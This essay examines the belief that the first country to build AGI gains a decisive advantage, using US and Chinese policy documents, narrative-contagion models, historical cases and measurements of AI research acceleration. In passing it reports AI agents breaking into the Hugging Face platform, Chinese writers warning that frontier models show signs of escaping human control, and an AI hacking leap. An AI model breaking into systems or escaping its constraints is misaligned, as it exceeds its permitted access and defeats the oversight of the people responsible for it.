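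Transformer describes a sharp reversal in policy from Biden to Trump, though both administrations framed AI as a race. A senator or official who promises to "win the AI race" may therefore want either to ban chip sales to China or to approve them.

### Which documents promise a decisive advantage?

None of these documents makes the full claim that the first country to build AGI could dominate all its rivals. The 2022 export rule does not describe a prize. Schmidt's commission used the language of winning and supremacy, but for a technology that it expected to spread. Biden's memorandum uses the phrase "a decisive edge" in a passage about what American institutions gained in the past from radar, GPS and nuclear propulsion. All three were valuable in war, but none let the United States dominate everyone else. The memorandum also has a classified annex on countering adversaries' use of AI, which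 might be more alarming than the public text.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission came closest. It predicted that leading in key technologies, especially ones that reward whoever gets there first, would shift the balance of power towards the leading country and benefit it economically "far into the 21st century". The prediction covered several technologies, including quantum computing, biotechnology and advanced batteries, and the commission thought China already had a clear advantage in batteries. It therefore cannot have meant that leading in one of them is enough to dominate the world, although the prediction sounds like a description of a decisive strategic advantage when read next to the AGI proposal. The commission asserted that AGI is worth a wartime effort without giving an argument for it.

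The Action Plan uses the strongest language but makes a weaker claim than that language suggests. Its first page quotes Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", but Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio expect to achieve this by selling products and setting standards. That resembles winning a winner-take-all market more than gaining a decisive strategic advantage. A country whose hospitals and banks run on American AI may find it hard to defy Washington, but it would still have its army, and China would still have its nuclear weapons.

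## Does China's leadership hold the same belief?

China's leaders want their country to be strong in AI, but there is little public evidence that they expect the first country to build AGI to dominate the rest. Their plans are mainly about getting Chinese industries to use AI. Superintelligence also appeared in Communist Party publications in 2026, usually as something people might fail to control.

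### What the plans ask for

The 2017 plan that alarmed American defence circles contains competitive language. *AGI*, a set of slides by Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), quotes its aim "to build China's first-mover advantage" alongside Putin's remark about ruling the world. The plan's aim is more modest than ruling the world, since a company can have a first-mover advantage without owning its market for ever. Reports of the plan's target for 2030 also differ. South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* describes it as overtaking the United States, while Transformer describes it as becoming a world leader in AI, which would not require overtaking the United States.

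Later plans are more practical. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the most comprehensive blueprint for China's AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which commits it to very little. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries that were slow to adopt electricity fell behind, but having it first did not give any country control over the others.

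Officials who privately expected AGI soon might still leave it out of a plan for spreading AI through the economy. US policy documents do not make the full case for a decisive strategic advantage either. The strongest American versions of that case came from forum writers, company founders and advisers, so a fair comparison has to include their Chinese counterparts.

The Chinese Communist Party's consistency over several years is better evidence of what it believes than one document's silence. Matt Sheehan, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that the Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. He thinks the AI+ Initiative fits how the Party imagined the technology six years earlier.

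### Two meanings of one term

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and Chinese writers sometimes use it for technology that already exists. *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (Su and Jia, 2025), a paper criticising comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, describes important breakthroughs in 通用人工智能 "represented by large language models", the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. An American who read "AGI" in a translation might think Su and Jia were announcing a far more dramatic advance.

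The Five-Year Plan has the same problem. Its Chinese wording can be translated as a promise to explore paths to "AGI", which suggests a race, or to "general-purpose AI", which suggests research funding. Always choosing the milder translation would also be a mistake, because the heads of some Chinese companies probably do mean what Sam Altman means by AGI.

Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. Someone who believes this has reason to invest in robots and may not think the company with the most chips for training language models is ahead.

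### Chips and money

A government determined to reach AGI first would probably gather its scarce advanced chips into one programme, but Transformer found no concerted move by the Chinese government to do so. Chinese laboratories also have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu, one of the best known, raised around $2 billion from its funding rounds and public share sale, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Anthropic raised more than thirty times Zhipu's total in a single round in May 2026. Alibaba can fund AI from its other businesses, so including it would probably narrow the gap.

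Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, has also announced 1 trillion yuan for AI and robotics, according to Amadori and colleagues. That is an enormous sum, but banks usually expect repayment, and a robot factory with customers is a safer borrower than a laboratory trying to build AGI.

The spending gap is good evidence that China has not been running the same race as American companies, but much weaker evidence of what its leaders want. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, explains that Chinese laboratories have too few advanced chips and too little capital to sensibly bet everything on computing power. American export controls are partly responsible for the chip shortage. Leaders who badly wanted AGI but couldn't buy the hardware might also put their money into factories and say little about superintelligence.

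The models that Chinese laboratories give away are more revealing. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, lists three leading Chinese models of 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, whose developers all published the full weights. It would be odd for Beijing to allow this, or for the American plan to support open weights, if either government expected a small lead to be decisive. However, a follower loses less than a leader by publishing its work, and Chinese laboratories may take business from American companies by doing so. Beijing might feel differently if a Chinese laboratory moved clearly ahead.

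### Companies with larger ambitions

Some Chinese companies do say they want AGI. The chief executives of DeepSeek and Zhipu have talked about pursuing it, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called it his company's primary objective. Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba among the established companies explicitly trying to build superintelligence.

Chinese AI companies also talk about recursive self-improvement, which American believers expect to turn a small lead into a permanent one. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post about Chinese views, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take human-level AI seriously but not yet the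 idea of AI far beyond it. If that is right, they hold only part of the winner-take-all belief, because the case for lasting domination depends heavily on what comes after AGI.

Graham Webster of Stanford also sees a cultural difference. He told Transformer that Americans treat AGI as a heroic story in which one laboratory or system reaches a frontier and begins a new era for humanity. He finds little of this in Chinese discussion. Kyle Chan of Brookings says Chinese developers are racing to make AI more efficient, get more people using it and put it into machines.

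These companies do not set state policy, but Chinese officials could still pick up the belief from them, just as OpenAI's warnings reached American officials. Nobody seems to have shown that this has happened.

### Superintelligence in Party publications

In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, published a dialogue on superintelligence, Peng and Zeng's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026). Peng Fei, a commentator at the paper, complained that some developed countries were developing superintelligence at full speed. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, replied that a country might build the first superintelligence without international help, but that making it safe for everyone would require cooperation. He said it would be better to go slightly slower than to rush. Zeng is not a typical voice, since he also runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, but the paper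 chose to publish his views.

Official interest grew after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026), an article on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, discusses the break-in. Zhong explains the danger with Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up the whole planet to make them. Zhong writes that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk, blames America's weak attention to safety, and rejects the idea of refusing to develop AI.

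Bostrom's ideas had therefore reached a Party outlet by the summer of 2026. Zhong borrowed the idea that people might lose control of AI, but did not mention Bostrom's other famous idea, that whoever controls AI could dominate the world.

Other Chinese writers have raised similar worries. Tang (2026), in *作答人工智能发展的时代之问*, asked whether people could remain masters of the world alongside machines more intelligent than they are. Tang heads Peking University's school of international studies, where one might expect more interest in which country wins. The title of a Fudan University report by Yang, Chen and colleagues, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (2026), refers to "the superintelligence era". Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, notes a warning in Beijing's AI safety framework that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend".

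The strongest warning came on 16 November, when *Qiushi* published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the problems of governing AI globally. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "intelligence burst". The warning about human survival is harder to interpret more mildly.

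*Qiushi* reprinted the passage eleven days later in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so its editors evidently stood by it. It may still be the journal's own view rather than the leadership's. Qing quotes President Xi Jinping's call to keep AI safe and controllable but does not attribute the warning about human survival to him.

The remedies are much milder than the warning. *Qiushi*'s extract from the end of the essay, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), recommends firm red lines, early-warning systems and keeping AI under human control. Since broad agreement is unlikely soon, it suggests that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health. It does not call for a slowdown. Someone who expected an intelligence explosion in a year or two would probably propose more urgent measures.

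Qing accepts that AI might improve itself very quickly, which is an important part of the case for a decisive advantage, but concludes that no country can manage the danger alone. I. J. Good also described an intelligence explosion without describing a race, and others later added the race. Chinese strategists could do the same. The essay is therefore evidence that China's leadership does not hold the winner-take-all belief today, but it may make the belief easier to adopt later.

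### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned about race rhetoric in 2018, made the fullest case against the idea that China is racing to superintelligence in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025). He argues that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win", and that China does not describe AI in those terms. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He points out that many of these actors stand to gain investment or looser regulation from the story.

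In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh finds it plausible that AI will at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He also worries about what happens when some officials believe this and others regard AI as an ordinary technology. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of what the weapons could do.

Some writers reply that a race plainly exists. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a few companies and the other between two superpowers. Zhou Li would agree with at least part of this, since he writes that every major country sees AI as a way to seize the commanding heights of future development. But that kind of rivalry doesn't require a point at which one side wins, so Ferguson's claim and Ó hÉigeartaigh's can both be true.

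The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that Washington and Beijing both know AGI is unsafe, but that each is more afraid of the other getting it first. This contradicts Ó hÉigeartaigh. The claim about Beijing needs evidence from China, but Zeng and Qing seem much more worried about losing control of AI than about coming second.

A more serious reply is that a secret programme would not appear in a five-year plan. Rendall and colleagues allow for this when they write that China is not obviously racing "at any rate in public". There are signs of growing secrecy. Reuters reported that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they might reveal confidential information or be detained there. Still, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way. Rendall and colleagues share their doubt, partly because neither country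 has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. A frontier programme would also be hard to hide, because it would need huge numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and many of the best researchers, and Chinese companies are competing for the same things. A small programme could stay secret more easily, but it would be unlikely to win.

The best reply is that intentions can change quickly. China already has strong laboratories, and its government could take over their data centres much faster than it could build new ones. So American planners have good reason to prepare for the response Sullivan and Feldman expect from China to an American superintelligence. But preparing for a possible race is different from telling Congress that one has already started, particularly if American behaviour affects whether it starts.

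### Has American race talk changed Chinese policy?

People who favor racing usually assume that China's leaders do not see AI as winner-take-all. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, they also tend to claim that China would race whatever the United States did, so there is little to gain from trying diplomacy first. Critics think American officials could bring about the race they describe. If Washington announces that it is pursuing dominance and cuts off China's supply of chips, Chinese leaders may conclude that they need AGI to protect themselves, and Americans would then think their original warning was correct. Gwern makes the related point in *'Winning' AI Arms Races* that a race is easy to win when only one side is running.

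One Chinese reaction on record is Beijing's instruction not to buy the H20, which followed Howard Lutnick's remark about addiction. But the instruction was about dependence on a foreign supplier, and would make sense even if AGI were impossible.

Qing complains that "certain countries" have repeatedly imposed export controls, and argues that this has reduced trust and delayed work on military AI and joint risk assessment. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the same controls as part of a struggle that many American policymakers regard as zero-sum and think will be won by whoever first reaches something like AGI. The American belief that the first to get there wins may therefore have damaged relations with China without persuading any Chinese leader that it is true. But Qing has a diplomatic interest in blaming Washington for the lack of cooperation.

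The most direct testimony comes from Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. One Chinese participant said the plan's first line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Critics of the race narrative would predict this, but the evidence is one unnamed person's remark, which Transformer reports through Sacks, and it doesn't show that policy changed. Over the following sixteen months, the *People's Daily* and *Qiushi* both published warnings about superintelligence, so the people arguing for caution still had an audience.

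Other claims are conjecture. The South China Morning Post suggests that fear of losing to the Americans lay behind the 2017 plan, but acknowledges that the timing could be a coincidence. American talk of an AI race with China mostly came after that plan and partly in response to it, so it can't have been the plan's main cause. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has warned that chip bans will spur Beijing to close the gap (Starrs and Slabaugh, 2025, *Will China win the AI race?*). He may well be right about chipmaking, but he has a commercial interest in selling chips, and wanting to make better chips is different from wanting to build AGI first. Rendall and colleagues only predict that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold.

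Even a clear change in Chinese policy would be hard to trace to American rhetoric, because Chinese leaders can also see what the technology is doing. Zhong was responding to the Hugging Face break-in, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) links Chinese attention to that risk that September with warnings from Anthropic's researchers. The case for a self-fulfilling race would be much stronger if Beijing had pooled its chips or told its labs to stop publishing their models soon after the Action Plan came out. A year after the plan, Moonshot released Kimi K3 along with its weights.

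## What makes the belief pass from one group to another?

Zhong's article for the *Qiushi* website used one of Nick Bostrom's ideas but left out the claim that the winner in AI gains a decisive prize, so something besides exposure must help that belief spread. The story may be catchy, or the people telling it may have something to gain. Officials may assume that their rivals already believe it. The belief may also spread because the argument for it is good and convinces people.

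### Shiller's epidemic model

The economist Robert Shiller (2017), in *Narrative Economics*, applied a 1927 model of infectious disease to the spread of stories. The model divides a fixed population into *S* people who have not yet caught the story, *I* people who are spreading it, and *R* people who have stopped. Three equations describe how the groups change over time:

- d*S*/d*t* = −*cSI*
- d*I*/d*t* = *cSI* − *rI*
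- d*R*/d*t* = *rI*

The contagion rate, *c*, measures how readily a meeting between a spreader and a newcomer turns the newcomer into a spreader. The recovery rate, *r*, measures how quickly spreaders forget the story or lose interest in it. The number of possible meetings is the number of newcomers, *S*, times the number of spreaders, *I*, so a story spreads slowly when few people tell it or few are left to convince.

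In Shiller's example, one person in a group of 100 starts telling a story, with *c* at 0.005 and *r* at 0.05. If time is measured in days, that person convinces someone about every two days at first (0.005 × 99 is roughly 0.5) and keeps telling the story for 20 days on average. The number of people telling it peaks at about two-thirds of the group, when only ten people remain unconvinced. After that, people lose interest faster than new ones join, and the story fades, although almost everyone has believed it at some point.

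How far a story spreads depends on the rate at which people pass it on (*c*) divided by the rate at which they lose interest (*r*). In a group of 100, it reaches more than half the people if that ratio is above about 0.014, when the first spreader convinces roughly 1.4 others. If the first spreader convinces fewer than one person on average, the story soon dies out. Telling a story slightly better can therefore greatly increase the number of people it reaches. Shiller concludes that an idea's long-run influence is evidence of how contagious it was, but little evidence that it was correct.

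His main example is the Laffer curve, which politicians used to argue that cutting high tax rates could pay for itself. The economist Arthur Laffer supposedly drew it on a restaurant napkin in 1974 for two White House officials, Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, though Laffer said he could not remember the dinner. Hardly anyone had heard of the curve until the journalist Jude Wanniski published the napkin story in 1978, and newspaper mentions peaked three years later.

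The case for a decisive strategic advantage also went years without a large audience. According to Transformer, it gained one in Washington only after ChatGPT came out. The comparison with the napkin is limited, because officials could try ChatGPT for themselves. Some of them may have responded to what it could do, without ever hearing a better version of the story.

### What it would take to fit the model to AI

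A researcher would need to know how many people adopt the belief each month, how many are still spreading it, how many have stopped, and how many could still adopt it. Counting how often newspapers print "AI race" gives a poor estimate of any of these numbers, since an article attacking the idea adds as much to the count as one promoting it. People can also stop talking about an idea but continue to act on it, a criticism of epidemic models that Shiller credits to Bartholomew. An investor who bought Anthropic shares because of a forum post may never mention the post again.

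A researcher would also need to know who had been in contact with whom. Suppose a thousand officials each decided, on the day DeepSeek released R1, that China was close behind. Mentions of a race would jump just as they would if the belief had spread from person to person, though none of the officials had persuaded another. A survey that asked the same officials and investors every few months what they believed, and where they had heard it, could distinguish persuasion from a shared reaction to the news, but nobody seems to have run one.

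*Epidemiological Expectations* (Carroll and Wang, 2022) surveys work in which economists have used full epidemic models to study other expectations about the future. For AI, the model describes one way the belief could have spread, but that it did spread this way is still a guess. Even in economics, Shiller knows of no experiments showing that stories cause recessions, though he cites some in which stories changed how people responded to marketing, health advice and appeals for charity.

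Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests why people might be slow to lose interest in AGI. Most hype is short-lived because the product arrives and disappoints someone. "Deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check it, and it is vague enough for very different investors to see what they want in it. In Shiller's terms, that would mean a low recovery rate. Belsunces Gonçalves bases the theory on statements by AGI's leading promoters and doesn't measure how long anyone keeps believing them. The theory also fits some winner-take-all claims badly because they include dates. Aschenbrenner has given a year for superintelligence, and Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck named the years in which the leaders would become impossible to catch.

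### Snyder on people who know more and profit from alarm

In *Imperial Temptations* (2003), the political scientist Jack Snyder asks why so many great powers convinced themselves that expansion would make them safer, when it usually made them new enemies. Part of his answer is that groups that stood to gain from expansion or military spending took over the debate, helped by information their critics lacked.

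In Germany before the First World War, the army and navy kept secret the internal documents that showed serious gaps in their plans for an offensive. Civilians lacked the information or expertise to challenge the military's public claims. The directors of Krupp, the steelmaker, subsidised the Navy League, a belligerent pressure group. In imperial Japan, a civilian planning board found the contradictions in the militarists' case, and the government fired the board's experts.

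Snyder thinks the people who start such stories may know they are false, but that their audiences often believe them. The Kaiser's ministers deliberately manipulated the public, and the next generation of Germans believed what it had heard. Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, calls this "blowback". If something similar has happened with AI, an official's obvious sincerity in 2026 is no evidence that the first people to warn of a race were sincere.

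Rendall and colleagues compare the AI industry's lobbying with Snyder's cases, though they allow that some people promoting the race narrative probably believe it. They note the resemblance but don't try to measure it. The comparison seems strongest for claims about how close AGI is, because AI companies know what their unreleased models can do and outsiders have trouble checking. It is much weaker for claims about China. When Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 about a secret Chinese project, they had far better access to Chinese secrets than he did.

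Snyder also noticed that advocates of expansion rarely admit any trade-offs. They say that the enemy is dangerous but easy to beat, and that the war will be cheap and win allies. When every consideration supports the same policy, he suspects that people chose the policy first. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House fits this pattern somewhat, since it gave a reason involving China for each of its main requests. But sincere people also collect every argument they can find for something they want.

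### The missile gap

Garrison Lovely compared the AI race to the missile gap, a useful comparison because historians can check the old estimates. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. American intelligence agencies then tried to estimate how many missiles the Soviets would build.

| Date | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
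|---|---|
| Estimate of December 1957 | Up to 10 ready at some point between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| Estimate of August 1958 | 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| Estimate of September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |
| Actual number in 1961 | 4 |

The higher forecast for 1961 was 125 times the real number.

Some of this fits Snyder's account. The US Air Force, which stood to get more bombers and missiles, gave higher figures than the Army and Navy did. John F. Kennedy attacked the Republicans over the gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. But President Eisenhower, who had some of the best secret information, doubted the gap. He had seen photographs from U-2 spy planes but did not want to reveal the flights by citing them, so secrecy protected the exaggeration even though the people keeping the secret didn't believe it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made things worse by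 boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

Satellite photographs settled the question of the missile gap in 1961. President Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had already told reporters that there was no gap. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. It had other reasons to build them, but the case also fits Bartholomew's point that a policy can outlast the story that helped win support for it.

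### Mirror-imaging

The missile estimates went wrong partly because analysts knew more about what Soviet factories could build than about what Soviet leaders had ordered. Khrushchev's government found its first intercontinental missile too cumbersome and chose to wait for better ones. Many analysts had assumed it would want a large force as soon as possible, because the US government would have wanted one.

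Intelligence analysts call this mistake of assuming that a rival thinks as you do "mirror-imaging". It can also make a rival look less threatening. India's 1998 nuclear tests surprised American analysts, even though the new governing party had campaigned on adding nuclear weapons to India's arsenal. An official review found that analysts had expected India's leaders to behave as Americans would in their place.

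The case for racing to build AI depends on having a rival, and mirror-imaging could lead people to assume that one exists. An American who thinks that the first country to build AGI will win everything may take it for granted that Chinese leaders think so too and must be racing. An article in Transformer makes this criticism, describing China as a mirror onto which American officials and technology leaders have projected "their own fears and dreams of AGI". In the same article, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment warns that the picture becomes less realistic the longer people repeat it. Sceptics who regard AI as an ordinary technology could make the reverse mistake by assuming that Beijing agrees with them.

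The evidence for mirror-imaging about AI is indirect. What many Americans say about China's published plans differs from the plans themselves. Mirror-imaging could explain the difference, but so could carelessness or a sales pitch. An intelligence assessment that inferred Chinese intentions from American ones would be much better evidence, but any such document is probably classified.

### What senators took from industry witnesses

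Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for signs that ideas had passed from one group to another in six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted about fifteen hours of testimony into themes. Three ideas came up often among industry witnesses and then among senators: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI carries American values, which she calls AI nationalism.

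Her best example concerns AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Altman said OpenAI's tools might "one day" help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems could not do this yet. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the qualification. Blumenthal had heard Altman and used the same two examples, which is decent evidence of borrowing, although almost anyone would mention cancer and climate change.

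Leach's other examples are weaker because the senators spoke before the industry witnesses they supposedly followed. She quotes William Dally of Nvidia saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using "the same metaphor", but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Leach also writes that senators took up AI nationalism after industry representatives had laid it out, and quotes Chris Coons's worry that China was building Communist Party values into its AI. Coons must have got the idea somewhere else, because he said this at the first hearing. Dally, who spoke about preserving America's lead, appears in her list of witnesses only at the third, and Rijul Gupta, who warned against copying China's approach to regulation, testified at the fifth.

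Leach set out to find industry-dominated ways of talking, so it is not surprising that she found them, and she does not count how often each group used them. It is also unclear how far industry dominated the witness list. She counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, a clear majority, but elsewhere says that 21 people testified, which would make industry slightly under half. Enormous claims about AI's value evidently do not come only from people who sell it. The largest that Leach quotes came from an academic, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who put the value at $14 quadrillion or more.

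No one in the passages she quotes says that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. Dally came closest, but he wanted only to keep a lead. The hearings therefore offer some evidence that senators repeat what witnesses tell them about AI, but almost none that they learned the winner-take-all belief this way.

It is easier to show how a belief spread when people name their sources, as Sytsma did with a LessWrong post and Amodei did with a RAND draft. In Amodei's case the idea went from a think tank to a company, whereas critics of lobbying usually describe ideas moving the other way. There is no comparable record for senators and presidents, so claims that they got the belief from companies or forums are inferred from timing, contacts and similar language.

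### Counting frames in the news

CSET, the Georgetown think tank, made an early attempt to measure the race narrative in the press. Its *Mainframes* (2020) examined more than 4,000 English-language articles published over seven years. The number of articles that framed AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell. A second study, *Contending Frames* (2021), compared the competition frame with three others: killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work.

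The number of articles telling the race story rose, but journalists were writing more about AI of every kind and the other stories were growing faster, so the increase doesn't show that the race story was taking over. Both studies are out of date because they ended before ChatGPT. A new count would have to separate articles about a race to AGI from those about ordinary commercial rivalry, which would be hard to do by searching for words like "race" and "lead".

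### Perhaps the argument persuades people

People who have never met can reach the same conclusion by thinking about the same evidence. If a reader agrees with Good or Bostrom because their reasons seem sound, that is enough to explain the agreement. The evidence has also moved in their favor on one important point. Rendall and colleagues report that expected dates for AGI have quickly moved closer, and that many people now expect it within a decade. They say the work coding agents already do in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of AI speeding up its own development. An official who took recursive self-improvement more seriously in 2026 than in 2021 may have been responding to such evidence.

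This explanation fits the people who argued about the steps well, such as Dan Wang and the members of LessWrong's reading group. People who weigh an argument accept some parts and reject others, which someone repeating a catchy story has less reason to do.

It works less well for the race narrative, which often spreads without the argument. Some of Trump's advisers, for example, wanted to win the race but doubted that AGI was near. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that it is an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Shiller's definition of a narrative allows for this, since it includes stories people tell because doing so seems to serve their interests. Someone who wants a data centre approved has a reason to mention China whatever they think about AGI, so race talk can spread much further than the belief.

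Sheehan and his Carnegie colleague Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar write that officials in Washington often ask them who is winning the AI race with China. The question shows how normal the race narrative has become there, but an official could ask it without having any view about what the winner would get.

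## Would the first to build far more capable AI keep the lead?

If the winner-take-all argument is sound, competitors should find it increasingly hard to catch up with the leader in AI. So far, they have usually matched a new model within months. But AI now does part of the work of AI research, which could make leads longer and more valuable. The public evidence from 2026 points to faster research at several laboratories rather than one pulling away from the rest.

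### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose two laboratories improve at the same speed, with one six months behind the other. If capability doubles every six months, the leader's system is always twice as capable as the follower's. If capability doubles every month, the leader is six doublings ahead, so its system is 64 times as capable. The ratio between the two systems is 2 raised to the power of the lead time divided by the doubling time. If progress speeds up, the follower can therefore stay six months behind while the gap in capability grows much larger.

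The best-known measured doubling time comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months. At that rate, a model six months ahead could complete tasks about 2.8 times as long.

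Such a factor is hard to interpret because capability has no natural unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's measure using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A 64-fold lead gives the leader power only if several other things are true. The measure has to track something useful, since a model far better at proving theorems may be no better at running a navy. The follower must be unable to copy the leader's work in less than six months. The leader needs enough chips to run its system widely, and factories, armed forces or customers through which to use it. It also has to act before its rivals respond and keep its AI under control.

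The leader also keeps its lead only if progress doesn't stop too soon. Suppose capability doubles every month but hits a limit at about 1,000 times today's level. A leader six months ahead would reach the limit in ten months and the follower in sixteen. The leader would have those six months to do something irreversible before the follower caught up.

### Why a lead might last

Recursive self-improvement could stop the follower from keeping pace. Suppose the leader's AI starts with a capability of 2 and the follower's with 1. The leader's AI then cuts its doubling time to one month, while the follower's still takes six. Six months later the leader is at 128 and the follower at 2, so the gap has grown from twofold to 64-fold. To stop falling further behind, the follower would have to find the same methods, and by then the leader might be doubling every week.

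A lab can also use a model in its own research without releasing it, so competitors have nothing to test or imitate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone who looked only at public models could believe progress had continued at its old rate, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Anthropic's unreleased models make that hard to believe. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies can run their models with far more computing power than ordinary users have.

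Hacking is probably the quickest way to turn a short lead into power, because a cyberattack doesn't need a new factory. In the letter that the Lowy Institute quotes, Dan Wang's examples of a decisive strategic advantage include a superintelligence that cripples an enemy's command-and-control systems. A smaller jump in hacking ability has already happened. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its ability to hack. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research institute Epoch AI, found the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though it was unclear how much better it was at finding them.

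Anthropic used the head start for defence, letting those organisations fix their software. Two months later it launched a model of the same class for general use. A government with the same head start could have attacked instead, but it would have had to act quickly, since each flaw stops being useful once somebody fixes it.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how well the company's AI agents do research. Without human intervention, the agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex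 coding tasks for running trained models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

Better models are only one possible reason the success rate rose. OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, and if they learned which ones suit agents, the rate would have risen even with the same models.

In a survey of 101 staff, the typical respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. But interviewees complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop". They credited humans with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, though they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. That change matters more than the amount of code agents write, because good ideas are harder to buy than programming time.

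In the most thorough outside study, a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration.

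METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with its rivals. If Anthropic alone had sped up to 1.9 times the old pace, its lead would grow by almost eleven months every year. If its rivals had sped up equally, its lead would stay the same number of months, but each month would represent more progress.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore have to take some of METR's conclusions on trust. The redactions also suggest that any lead Anthropic has may not be secure, because a company with a secure lead would have less need to worry that competitors might learn from a safety assessment.

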